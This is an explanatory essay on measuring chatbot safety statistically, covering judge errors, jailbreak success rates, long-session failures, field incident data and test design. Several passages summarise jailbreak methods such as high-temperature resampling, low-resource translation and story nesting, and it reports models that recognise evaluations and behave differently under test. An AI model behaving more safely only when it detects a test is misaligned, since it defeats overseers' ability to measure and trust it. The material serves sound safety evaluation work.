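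It makes sense to test more long sessions than a random sample would include, then weight the results by how common each length is. A random sample of 300 sessions from this mix would include only about three with 200 turns. If testers instead ran 100 sessions of each length and found no failures, they could at least rule out a failure rate above 3 percent in the 200-turn sessions.

The length of past users' conversations is a poor guide to how long an attacker will continue, because an attacker will keep going for as long as it seems worthwhile. A test that simulates an attacker should therefore run up to the product's limit on conversation length, or to a stated number of turns if there is no limit. Some chatbots also remember earlier chats, and harm in released products has reportedly developed over months, so a single session in the company's records may be only part of the relevant conversation.

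Outside testers rarely have access to records of how long users' sessions last. Developers could help by publishing the distribution of session lengths, which reveals nothing about any individual user. All testers should report the longest session they ran, how many sessions reached each length, and why the others ended. A survival curve covers only lengths up to the longest conversation tested, so finding no failures in ten turns doesn't limit how high the risk could be at the eleventh.

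## Errors in scoring and test conditions

A clean result can be misleading even if the testers ran enough trials, tried many kinds of attack and held long conversations. The judge may have missed failures, or the company may have released something different from what it tested. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate with the survival rate in a drug trial. The survival rate matters mostly as an estimate for future patients, and an attack success rate likewise estimates something beyond the attacks that testers ran. The quantity it estimates depends on the goals, the conditions of the attack (such as the model's settings and the attacker's access), the definition of success and the rule for combining several attempts at one goal. The judge that scores the attempts only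 approximates the definition of success. Two rates can be compared if both accurately measure comparable quantities.

Published comparisons often give one attack more attempts than another. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which only changes the settings that control a model's randomness, succeeded on 89 percent of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31 percent for an established attack. Their attack generated eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The older attack got one reply per request. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

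When the experiment was repeated with 49 replies at every setting, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures (the settings with the most randomness). The chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Most of the advantage therefore came from combining randomness with many tries.

The researchers also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model. With 50 replies per request at a temperature of 2.0, the judge found at least one success for 83 percent of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88 percent against the same model with about as many tries, and most of the others were below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the jailbreaks did no better than repeating the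 plain request.

The 83 percent figure probably overstates the rate of harmful answers. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests labelled as political violations and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

The judge may also have inflated the figure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies from the same model to each of 50 plain requests, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. A classifier from Huang and colleagues, who also supplied Chouldechova's judge, counted 80 percent of the requests as successes. A larger model with detailed scoring instructions counted 50 percent, and one researcher's informal reading gave about 42 percent.

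The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks, as it did in Feng and colleagues' tests on the small model Vicuna-7B. A method that keeps rewriting the request succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for one that nests the request in a story, but the rewriting method was allowed up to 25 replies and the story method only one. When both were limited to five replies, the story method succeeded 66 percent of the time and the rewriting method 16 percent, although the rewriting method had also been cut from five parallel searches to one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unchanged request as many times as the attack is allowed to try, to separate the effect of the attack from that of repetition.

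### Judges that disagree

The simplest judge searches a reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. By this standard, translating requests into languages with little training data had the highest success rate of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, at 96.0 percent. The same attack ranked last, at 2.7 percent, when the larger model with scoring instructions was the judge. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that in 31 the chatbot had only translated the request back into English.

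Neither of the other two judges was consistently stricter. The classifier gave the translation attack 62.7 percent, far more than the larger model did, but it gave the story attack zero, compared with the larger model's 37.3 percent. Nguyen and colleagues did not check any of the judges against independent human labels, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong. Two judges may also disagree because they apply different rules, as SecureBio and FAR.AI did in their biology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

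Once there is a written rule, testers can describe a judge by two error rates. Its *true positive rate* (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. The rate that the testers can expect to measure is

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Correcting for these errors requires knowing more than the judge's overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems really succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80 percent of replies from each. For the first system, the judge correctly identifies 90 percent of successful attacks but also counts 30 percent of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60 percent. For the second, those figures are 76 and 16 percent, and the measured success rate is 46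 percent. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. In 10,000 trials, the chatbot will fail about ten times, and the judge will flag nine of those failures. It will also flag about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable replies. Only nine of the about 109 flags will be correct, and the measured failure rate will be 1.09 percent, almost eleven times the true rate.

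Human audits have found many false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 preprint on safety judges, reports that human raters reviewed 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 of them (22 percent) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than guessing. Because one judge had already flagged all the replies, they were probably harder than average, and the other judges would not necessarily do as badly on ordinary replies.

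Sampling many replies per request, as Angell and colleagues did with 10,000, gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

### Missed failures and the upper bound

False alarms make a chatbot look worse than it is, so they can't create a clean result. Missed failures can. If the judge catches a share TPR of real failures, and the testers make no allowance for false alarms, the upper bound after n clean trials rises from about 3/n to

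3/(n × TPR).

If a judge misses 40 percent of failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures rises from about 3/n to 5/n. For 1,000 such trials, the bound is 0.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent. To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would need 4,992 such trials instead of 2,995.

A judge's sensitivity can also change with the style of the replies. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that stylistic changes to a model's output could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same data. If such a change cut the share of failures a judge caught from 90 to 66 percent, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3.3/n to 4.5/n. They also found that deliberate manipulation of the output could make some judges pass every harmful reply as safe, in which case a clean result sets no upper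 bound.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to miss any failure. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case where that was false. They studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders in simulated conversations of five to nine turns. In 100 conversations the automated check reported no failures, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as errors in handling a customer's confirmation of an order.

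The judge model had detected many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220 conversations, but none of the 125 counted as a failure. The final verdict depended only on whether the chatbot crashed, stopped replying or failed a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect. The judge's scoring form also had no category for losing track of an order, and the judge filed nearly all of these problems under "brand voice". This was one company's system, and most of the defects were faults of service, but a safety test could fail in the same way. Before testers trust a report of no failures, they should run known failures through the whole scoring process and check whether any are scored as failures.

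### Checking and correcting the judge

The most direct remedy for false alarms is to have people read every flagged reply. In the example with 109 flags, this takes perhaps a day and shows that nine are real failures. It doesn't find the failures that the judge missed, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of the 9,891 unflagged replies. If they read 500 and find no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on missed failures among the rest is still nearly 60. If they read 3,000 and find none, the limit is about eight.

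A cheaper way to estimate sensitivity is to give the judge replies that people have already confirmed as failures, perhaps from a weaker model. If the judge flags 90 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 82 to 95 percent. This works only if the known failures resemble those of the system under test.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Two people independently reviewed 80 of Zhang and colleagues' conversations. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine. They disagreed about eight, and in seven of those cases one reviewer had missed a defect. At least two people should therefore label part of the sample independently, and the report should state how often they agreed.

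Testers can also correct the measured rate by solving the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to it that uses human-labelled replies to estimate the judge's errors. In the example, the correction gives (1.09 − 1)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.1 percent, which matches the true rate.

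The correction gives the right answer only because the example assumes that the testers know the judge's error rates exactly. If they estimated the false positive rate from 1,000 acceptable replies, ten of which the judge wrongly flagged, the 95 percent interval would run from 0.48 to 1.83 percent. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from below zero, which is impossible, to 0.7 percent. If the measured rate were 30 percent, the same uncertainty would move the corrected rate only between 32 and 33 percent. The correction is therefore useful for attacks that often succeed, but for rare failures there is no good substitute for reading the flagged replies.

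*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that correcting a measured failure rate for the judge's errors gives unstable results when the judge barely distinguishes failures from acceptable replies, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero. Testers who reuse one set of error rates for several models also assume that the judge errs at the same rates on each.

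For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues had people label 600 replies and found that their automated judge missed 23.6 percent of real successes and raised false alarms on 2.3 percent of the other replies. These rates imply that about 58 of the 405 replies the judge marked as unsuccessful, or one in seven, were real successes.

They report error rates by model and by domain, which few testers do. False alarms were most common for chemical weapons, at 7.6 percent, and the miss rate for cyber requests was 11.4 percent. But the sample did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no recorded jailbreaks, for which the judge's misses matter most. It included 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but those models had rarely failed in preliminary runs, so their replies probably contained too few successful jailbreaks to estimate the miss rate well. The two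 counts of zero therefore depend on a judge whose ability to detect jailbreaks was measured mainly on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Differences between the tested and the deployed system

Even perfectly scored results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. An update to the model can fix one weakness and leave or worsen others. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of their expert's universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, but the number in every other domain stayed the same or rose. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even models trained in the same way can have different weaknesses. A clean result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the developer describes the update as minor. Outside testers may not know that the model has been updated. *A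 Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out commercial models partly because companies often change or withdraw them without notice.

The system prompt and randomness settings can also differ between testing and release. If a developer tests the chatbot at the least random setting and releases it at a more random one, the failure rate for single replies may change little, as Chouldechova and colleagues found, but users who ask repeatedly will see more failures. The developer may also loosen its filters after complaints about refusals, or apply them in its own app but not for business customers who build on the model.

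Tools, such as web search or access to a user's files, expose a chatbot to prompt injection. Memory can carry a concession from one conversation into a later one. Timm and colleagues tested neither. They sent each attack as a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and scored the text that came back. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but it leaves out much of what a finished product does.

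Some differences make the deployed system safer than the tested one. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the company suspends an account after 20 attempts. An attacker then has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once per account, compared with 98 percent for someone who can make 392 attempts without being suspended. Testers whose accounts are exempt from suspension face a weaker defence than real attackers, so if they find no failures, that is stronger evidence of safety than it looks. But an attacker with 20 accounts also has about a 98 percent chance, unless the company can link the accounts.

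Differences between the test setup and the released product can make the measured failure rate too high or too low, so testers can't allow for them with a standard safety margin. Testers can repeat part of the test on the released product through an ordinary account, though this checks only the effect of the configuration. If 300 attacks chosen at random from those that failed before release all fail again, testers can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of that whole group would now succeed.

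### Models that recognise a test

Even an identical system may behave differently if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined it in 37 models with freely downloadable weights. Twenty-four distinguished tests from ordinary use better than chance, but none did so very well. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

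Behaviour also changed. When the researchers framed requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. Of the 140 framing effects they measured on HarmBench requests, 21 were statistically significant, and the largest increase in compliance was 30 points. About seven would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so most of the 21 are probably real, but the other 119 comparisons showed no clear effect.

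Nayan and colleagues warn that tests overstate how safely models behave in use. The fall in refusals suggests that tests understate it, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may answer a request in a test that it would refuse from a real user. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) offers a possible reason why both can happen. It separates replies that mention a test of the model's abilities from those that mention a test of its safety, and finds that the first kind predicts compliance. The overall rate at which a model mentions being tested can therefore change while the part that matters for safety stays the same.

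Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved only slightly differently when they said they were being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

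Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of test conversations as tests and never fails in those, but behaves normally in the rest. If a thousand trials find no failures, only 200 of them could have revealed one, and the upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. If the judge also misses 40 percent of failures, the bound rises to 2.5 percent. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials can set an upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use.

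Nobody knows how often most chatbots recognise that they are being tested. Counting the replies that mention a test gives only a rough estimate, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. Testers can send the same requests in an obviously artificial form and inside realistic conversations, then compare the failure rates. Developers can go further because they have access to the model's internal state. Hua and colleagues adjusted their model's internal state so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Without such access, an outside evaluator may have to leave the question open. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

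## Evidence from chatbots in public use

Once a company releases a chatbot, it soon has records of far more conversations than any test could produce. Users write in their own words about their own problems, for as long as they like. A fault triggered only by an odd request or a two-hour session may therefore appear even if no tester thought of it.

Records of failures in public use are much less complete than records from a test. In a test, a judge scores every reply and the testers know what they attempted. In public use, nobody reads most conversations, so the company knows only about failures that a classifier flags or somebody reports. It also doesn't know how many people tried to attack the chatbot. Ten successful attacks in a month could come from 20 attempts or from 100,000. If the number of successful attacks falls to five after a repair, the repair may have worked, or some attackers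 may have moved to another product.

### Test prompts and real queries

Kaur compared the test prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity both by shared words and by meaning, as represented by a neural network. Test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to real queries.

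Some of this gap is unsurprising, because people ask chatbots about many different things, and two real queries picked at random may have just as little in common. Kaur also measured the distance between whole sets of prompts and found that the two test sets were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes that the test sets don't represent ordinary use and that they sample a narrow, partly redundant range of attacks. The distances fit the first conclusion better than the second, since two redundant sets should be closer to each other than to everyday questions.

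The comparison covers only ordinary use. A set of attack prompts could differ greatly from everyday questions and still resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the test sets. Even a collection taken from a developer's own records would probably contain mostly attacks the developer had detected.

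### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with selected users in more than 169 countries. After the first week, it reported in its series of posts *The new Bing & Edge* that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". It had also found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into unhelpful replies in an unintended tone. Microsoft suspected that the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. The company expected that most users would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

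Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. According to its data, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60. It said it had set the original limits because of "a handful of cases" of long and intricate sessions, which it acknowledged internal testing would not typically find.

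Fifty messages make about 25 turns. If testers had copied the lengths of 100 real sessions chosen at random, there is a 37 percent chance that none of their tests would have reached 50 messages. Users found the problem within a week of public use, but Microsoft didn't publish the failure rate for long sessions, so outsiders can't tell how common it was. The approval figure didn't help find it, because a product can please most users while failing badly in a few conversations.

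The cap protected users, but it also kept every session under 15 questions, so a lack of complaints about long sessions couldn't show that the model had improved. Microsoft later reported changes to the chatbot's behaviour, including fixes for replies that had seemed defensive or adversarial. To find out whether those changes also worked in long sessions, Microsoft would have had to let some testers exceed the limit.

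### ChatGPT and users in crisis

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness, with much more at stake, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. OpenAI also said that some content had got past its filters, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

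Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often users showed signs of crisis and reported results for an updated model. The last column below is calculated from the scores on OpenAI's difficult test conversations.

| Area | Users showing signs in a week | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard on difficult tests, before and after | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Fall on difficult tests |
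|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% and 92% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 77% and 91% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% and 97% | About 80% | 94% |

The Australian Psychological Society put the 0.15 percent of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare, which is true as a share of all conversations, but by the Society's estimate they involve more than a million people each week.

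The 1.2 million are people who showed signs of crisis, and OpenAI doesn't state how many of them received a bad reply. OpenAI chose the conversations in the difficult tests because they were likely to cause failures, so it would be wrong to apply the 9 percent failure rate from those tests and conclude that 108,000 people did. The number can't be worked out from the 65 percent fall in real use either, because that could be a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

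The estimate of 1.2 million also depends on how well OpenAI's system detects such conversations. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it publishes neither the rate of false alarms nor the rate of missed cases. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, that would be about 800,000 people a week. People who hide their intentions would make the estimate too low instead. OpenAI describes the figures as initial estimates that may change materially.

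Clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time when rating replies as desirable or undesirable. Despite their disagreements, they found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. These results can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table, which use a more recent baseline, the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025.

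The update reduced substandard replies in all three areas, both on the difficult tests and in real use. The reductions were similar in size only for suicide and self-harm. In the other two areas, the tests showed a larger fall. The likely reason is that OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), so the older version was bound to score poorly. A replacement that was no better overall would probably still have scored higher on these tests, because it would have failed on partly different cases.

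In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced a further update for cases in which signs of risk build up gradually. In long test conversations, "safe-response performance" improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others.

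OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If OpenAI means that safe replies became 50 percent more common, the earlier version gave them in at most two thirds of the suicide and self-harm cases. The 95 percent figure could still be right, because it came from different conversations, but a high score on one set of long conversations would have been a poor guide to another.

The same update addressed risk that builds up across separate chats. ChatGPT can now use short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests, this improved safe responses by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. A company that reviews chats one at a time could miss unsafe responses to this kind of risk, because the later chat may look harmless without the earlier one. The announcement doesn't update the estimates of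 how many users show signs of crisis.

### Fixed prompts, red teaming and field use compared

OpenAI compared its tests with real use only for its own product. The American standards agency NIST ran a pilot that applied three methods to the same chatbots (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that a chatbot should withhold.

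In "model testing", NIST sent each application a short list of fixed prompts. In "red teaming", people tried to make it break its rules. In "field testing", people used it to complete the task and chatted for as long as they liked. Annotators assessed the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, using a method that *Branching Out* (2025) explains. The report gives three examples, and NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another:

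| Method | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, overall risk | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, overall risk | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field use, overall risk | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Fixed prompts, rule-breaking only | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Red teaming, rule-breaking only | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Field use, rule-breaking only | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

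For each of the three applications, a different method gave the highest overall risk. A developer that used only fixed prompts would have been reassured about the trip planner and alarmed about the meal planner. With either of the other two methods, it would have seen much less reason to prioritize fixing one over the other. Scores for rule-breaking alone were higher in red teaming than in field use for all three applications, as expected when people are trying to cause failures.

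The pilot is too small to establish a general pattern. Annotators assessed 508 conversations across all the applications and methods, and the meal planner's high score on fixed prompts came from only eight prompts. NIST is still developing ways to measure the uncertainty in its scores, so a gap like the one between 2.88 and 2.36 may not reflect a real difference. The field testers were doing assigned tasks, which is more realistic than following a fixed script but still not public use.

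The pilot also shows a difference between what annotators and testers noticed. In five of the six comparisons, scores based on the testers' perceptions were lower than those based on the annotators' labels. The questionnaires covered partly different questions, so this doesn't directly measure missed failures. But if people often overlook faults in replies about recipes and train journeys, a company can't rely on its users to report faults in advice on harder subjects.

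### Tests built from real conversations

Companies can also use past conversations to test a new model before releasing it. With the replay method of Williams and colleagues, described earlier, a developer could publish its expected failure rates before release and compare them with the rates observed afterward. This would show more clearly than most other safety evidence whether the developer was wrong.

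Replaying old conversations won't show whether a new model would have led users in a worse direction over, say, 20 turns, because users wrote their messages in response to the old model and the new model supplies only one reply. Outside researchers also lack access to a company's records. Williams and colleagues found that the public WildChat conversations were a useful starting point but not a substitute for representative traffic.

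Another approach is to study real failures and then write new tests that reproduce their causes. Ye, Tao and colleagues did this with failures of a large Chinese chatbot in *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026). They argue that raw records make poor tests because nobody can control or reproduce the conditions and because several possible causes are mixed together. They identified six recurring causes and wrote 209 artificial conversations of 12 to 76 turns to test for them. In one, a user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for a list of easy flowers to grow. A model that has lost track of the cat may recommend lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

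To check how much of real use the six causes covered, the researchers examined 1,875 conversations that a filter had flagged as likely problems. Of these, 1,354 contained a substantive fault, and 643 of those matched one of the six causes. The rest mostly involved invented facts, technical errors, gaps in knowledge or problems with refusals. A model could therefore pass all 209 tests and still have most of the kinds of fault found in the audit. The 72 percent fault rate applies only to the flagged conversations, not to the chatbot's conversations in general.

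The bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers before trying them on real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed calls to the bank's software tools. But the simulation used artificial responses for some of those tools, so it couldn't show everything that might go wrong in the real system. Nubank therefore uses simulation to choose which versions to try and bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers.

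### Estimating the failures that nobody detected

A company with two ways of detecting failures can use the overlap in what they find to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population they marked.

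Suppose that in one month a classifier finds 60 failures and users report 40, and that 12 failures appear on both lists. The classifier therefore found 12 of the 40 reported failures, or 30 percent. If it found 30 percent of all failures as well, the total is

60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different failures, so about 112 of the estimated 200 went undetected. If the chatbot held 10 million conversations that month and each failure came from a different one, the failure rate was about one in 50,000.

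The small overlap makes the estimate imprecise. A version of the formula designed for small samples gives 191, with a 95 percent interval from about 117 to 265.

The method assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. This is doubtful for chatbots, because a blatant failure, such as an openly abusive reply, is easy for both a classifier and a user to spot. Such failures make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If only six of the 12 shared failures would have appeared on both lists without this effect, the estimate should have been about 400.

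The estimate can also be too high. If the classifier blocks some of the replies it flags, users never see those replies and can't report them. Suppose the true total is 200, but blocking removes from the users' list six failures that the classifier also flagged. The users' list falls to 34 and the overlap to six, so the formula gives 60 × 34 / 6 = 340.

Both channels may miss some failures. A criminal who gets useful instructions won't report them, and the classifier may miss them too if they are in a language it handles badly. Another 300 such failures would leave both lists unchanged, so the formula would still give 200 when the true total was 500.

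People also have to check both lists for false alarms before applying the formula. If 20 of the classifier's 60 flags were false alarms and none of those were on the users' list, removing them would lower the estimate from 200 to 133. People must then match the lists correctly, because counting one failure as two makes the overlap too small.

A company can avoid the independence problem by having people review a random sample of conversations, since a random choice doesn't depend on what the classifier or users noticed. But if one conversation in 50,000 contains a failure, a random sample of 10,000 has only an 18 percent chance of including any. Capture-recapture takes less work because it uses failures the company has already found. I would treat its result as a rough check on whether the known failures are most of the total, not as an upper bound.

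### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives the chatbot to a small group first and widens access if nothing serious goes wrong. Bing's preview was one example, and in July 2026 OpenAI described another, involving a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

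Finding no failures in an early stage is weaker evidence that they are rare if some failures go undetected, as is also true of a test. If the first stage produces 100,000 independent conversations and a classifier that catches 30 percent of failures finds none, the upper bound is 3/(100,000 × 0.3), or one failure in 10,000 conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, that would allow up to 1,000 failures daily.

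The bound also depends on later users resembling the first ones. Staff and enthusiasts may test a new chatbot harder than most people, which helps to find faults, but they may include few children, people in crisis or criminals. A company that starts with business customers, for example, learns little about how the chatbot responds to teenagers.

### Bug bounties and incident reports

Readers can interpret a bug bounty as a timed campaign, like Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, if it records how many people took part and how long they worked. If a company states only that it received no valid reports, readers can't tell whether hundreds of skilled people failed or nobody tried. A programme that pays only for universal jailbreaks also gives people no reason to submit a single piece of dangerous medical advice, and an attacker may earn more by selling a jailbreak than by reporting it.

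Incident reports from ordinary users have a similar problem, because a failure enters the company's records only if a user notices it, reports it and convinces the company that it was real. Suppose a chatbot fails 10,000 times in a month. If users notice 30 percent of the failures and report 5 percent of those, the company receives 150 reports. If it confirms two thirds of them, it records 100 incidents, or 1 percent of the failures.

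If the company then moves the report button somewhere less visible, and users report only 1 percent of the failures they notice, the number of recorded incidents falls to 20. The chatbot would appear five times safer although it hadn't changed. A rise in reports can be just as misleading, because news coverage of one case may prompt other users to report failures that happened months earlier.

A single report with the full conversation may be enough for the developer to reproduce the fault, work out which safeguard failed and look for similar cases in its records. Without the conversation, the developer may not be able to tell whether the failure came from the last message or from something the user wrote fifty turns earlier.

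## Designing a protocol and stating what it shows

Testers can avoid many of these problems by making the important decisions before they see any results. Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that answers health questions and expects it to hold one million conversations a month. The company and its results are invented, but the calculations would be the same for a real product.

### The failure rule and the claim

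Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the harm a product could do and work back to how it might happen. The company's clinicians do this, and decide that a conversation contains a serious failure if the chatbot does any of the following:

- It recommends a dose or combination of medicines that is likely to cause serious injury.
- It doesn't send a user who describes signs of an emergency to get urgent care.
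- It tells a user to stop a prescribed treatment without consulting the prescriber.
- It encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it.

The clinicians add examples of replies that fall just inside and just outside each rule. A conversation with several bad replies counts as one failure. It still counts if the chatbot later corrects itself, because the user may already have acted on the advice.

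The company wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations contain a serious failure. At a million conversations a month, that allows up to 100 serious failures a month. The company should report this number alongside the rate, because a manager who accepts a rate of 0.01 percent may not accept 100 serious failures a month. If the managers would accept only ten, the claim becomes fewer than 1 in 100,000, and the test needs nearly 300,000 conversations.

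### A sample of ordinary conversations

By the zero-failure formula, the company needs 29,956 independent conversations without a failure, assuming perfect scoring. If the scoring catches 90 percent of serious failures, the number rises to about 33,300.

The company takes its opening questions at random from its telephone advice line and website search box, so that topics, languages and types of user appear about as often as they will in use. It sets session lengths from a small pilot and uses each question only once. If it had written 11 versions of each of 3,000 questions, even a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same question would have made the 33,000 conversations equivalent to about half as many independent ones.

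At ten minutes each, 33,300 conversations with real people would take 5,550 hours, so the company has a language model play the users. To check whether the simulated users are realistic, it recruits people for 1,000 conversations. Serious failures are too rare to compare in a sample that small, so the company compares minor errors. If the chatbot makes minor errors in 9 percent of conversations with people and 4 percent of those with simulated users, the simulated conversations are probably too easy, and the company should improve the simulated users before the main test.

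An acceptable overall failure rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose 2 percent of users describe signs of an emergency. The sample would include about 670 of them, and if none of those conversations failed, the upper bound on the group's failure rate would still be 0.5 percent. With 20,000 such users a month, that bound allows up to 100 failures a month. The company therefore runs another 3,000 emergency conversations, which would lower the group's bound to about 0.1 percent if none failed. It leaves these out of the main sample because they would overrepresent emergencies.

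Before the test, the company records the model version, system prompt, randomness settings, filters, tools and memory settings. Nobody changes them until the test is over.

### The adversarial arm

A sample of ordinary conversations provides almost no evidence about attackers, so the adversarial arm needs its own claim. The company chooses to test the claim that a skilled attacker working with a clinician has less than a 25 percent chance of getting forbidden content within 20 hours. A claim that nobody could succeed would be unrealistic, because the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

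The company runs this arm first because attacks are more likely than ordinary conversations to lead to a repair, and a repair would waste the 33,300 conversations if they had already taken place.

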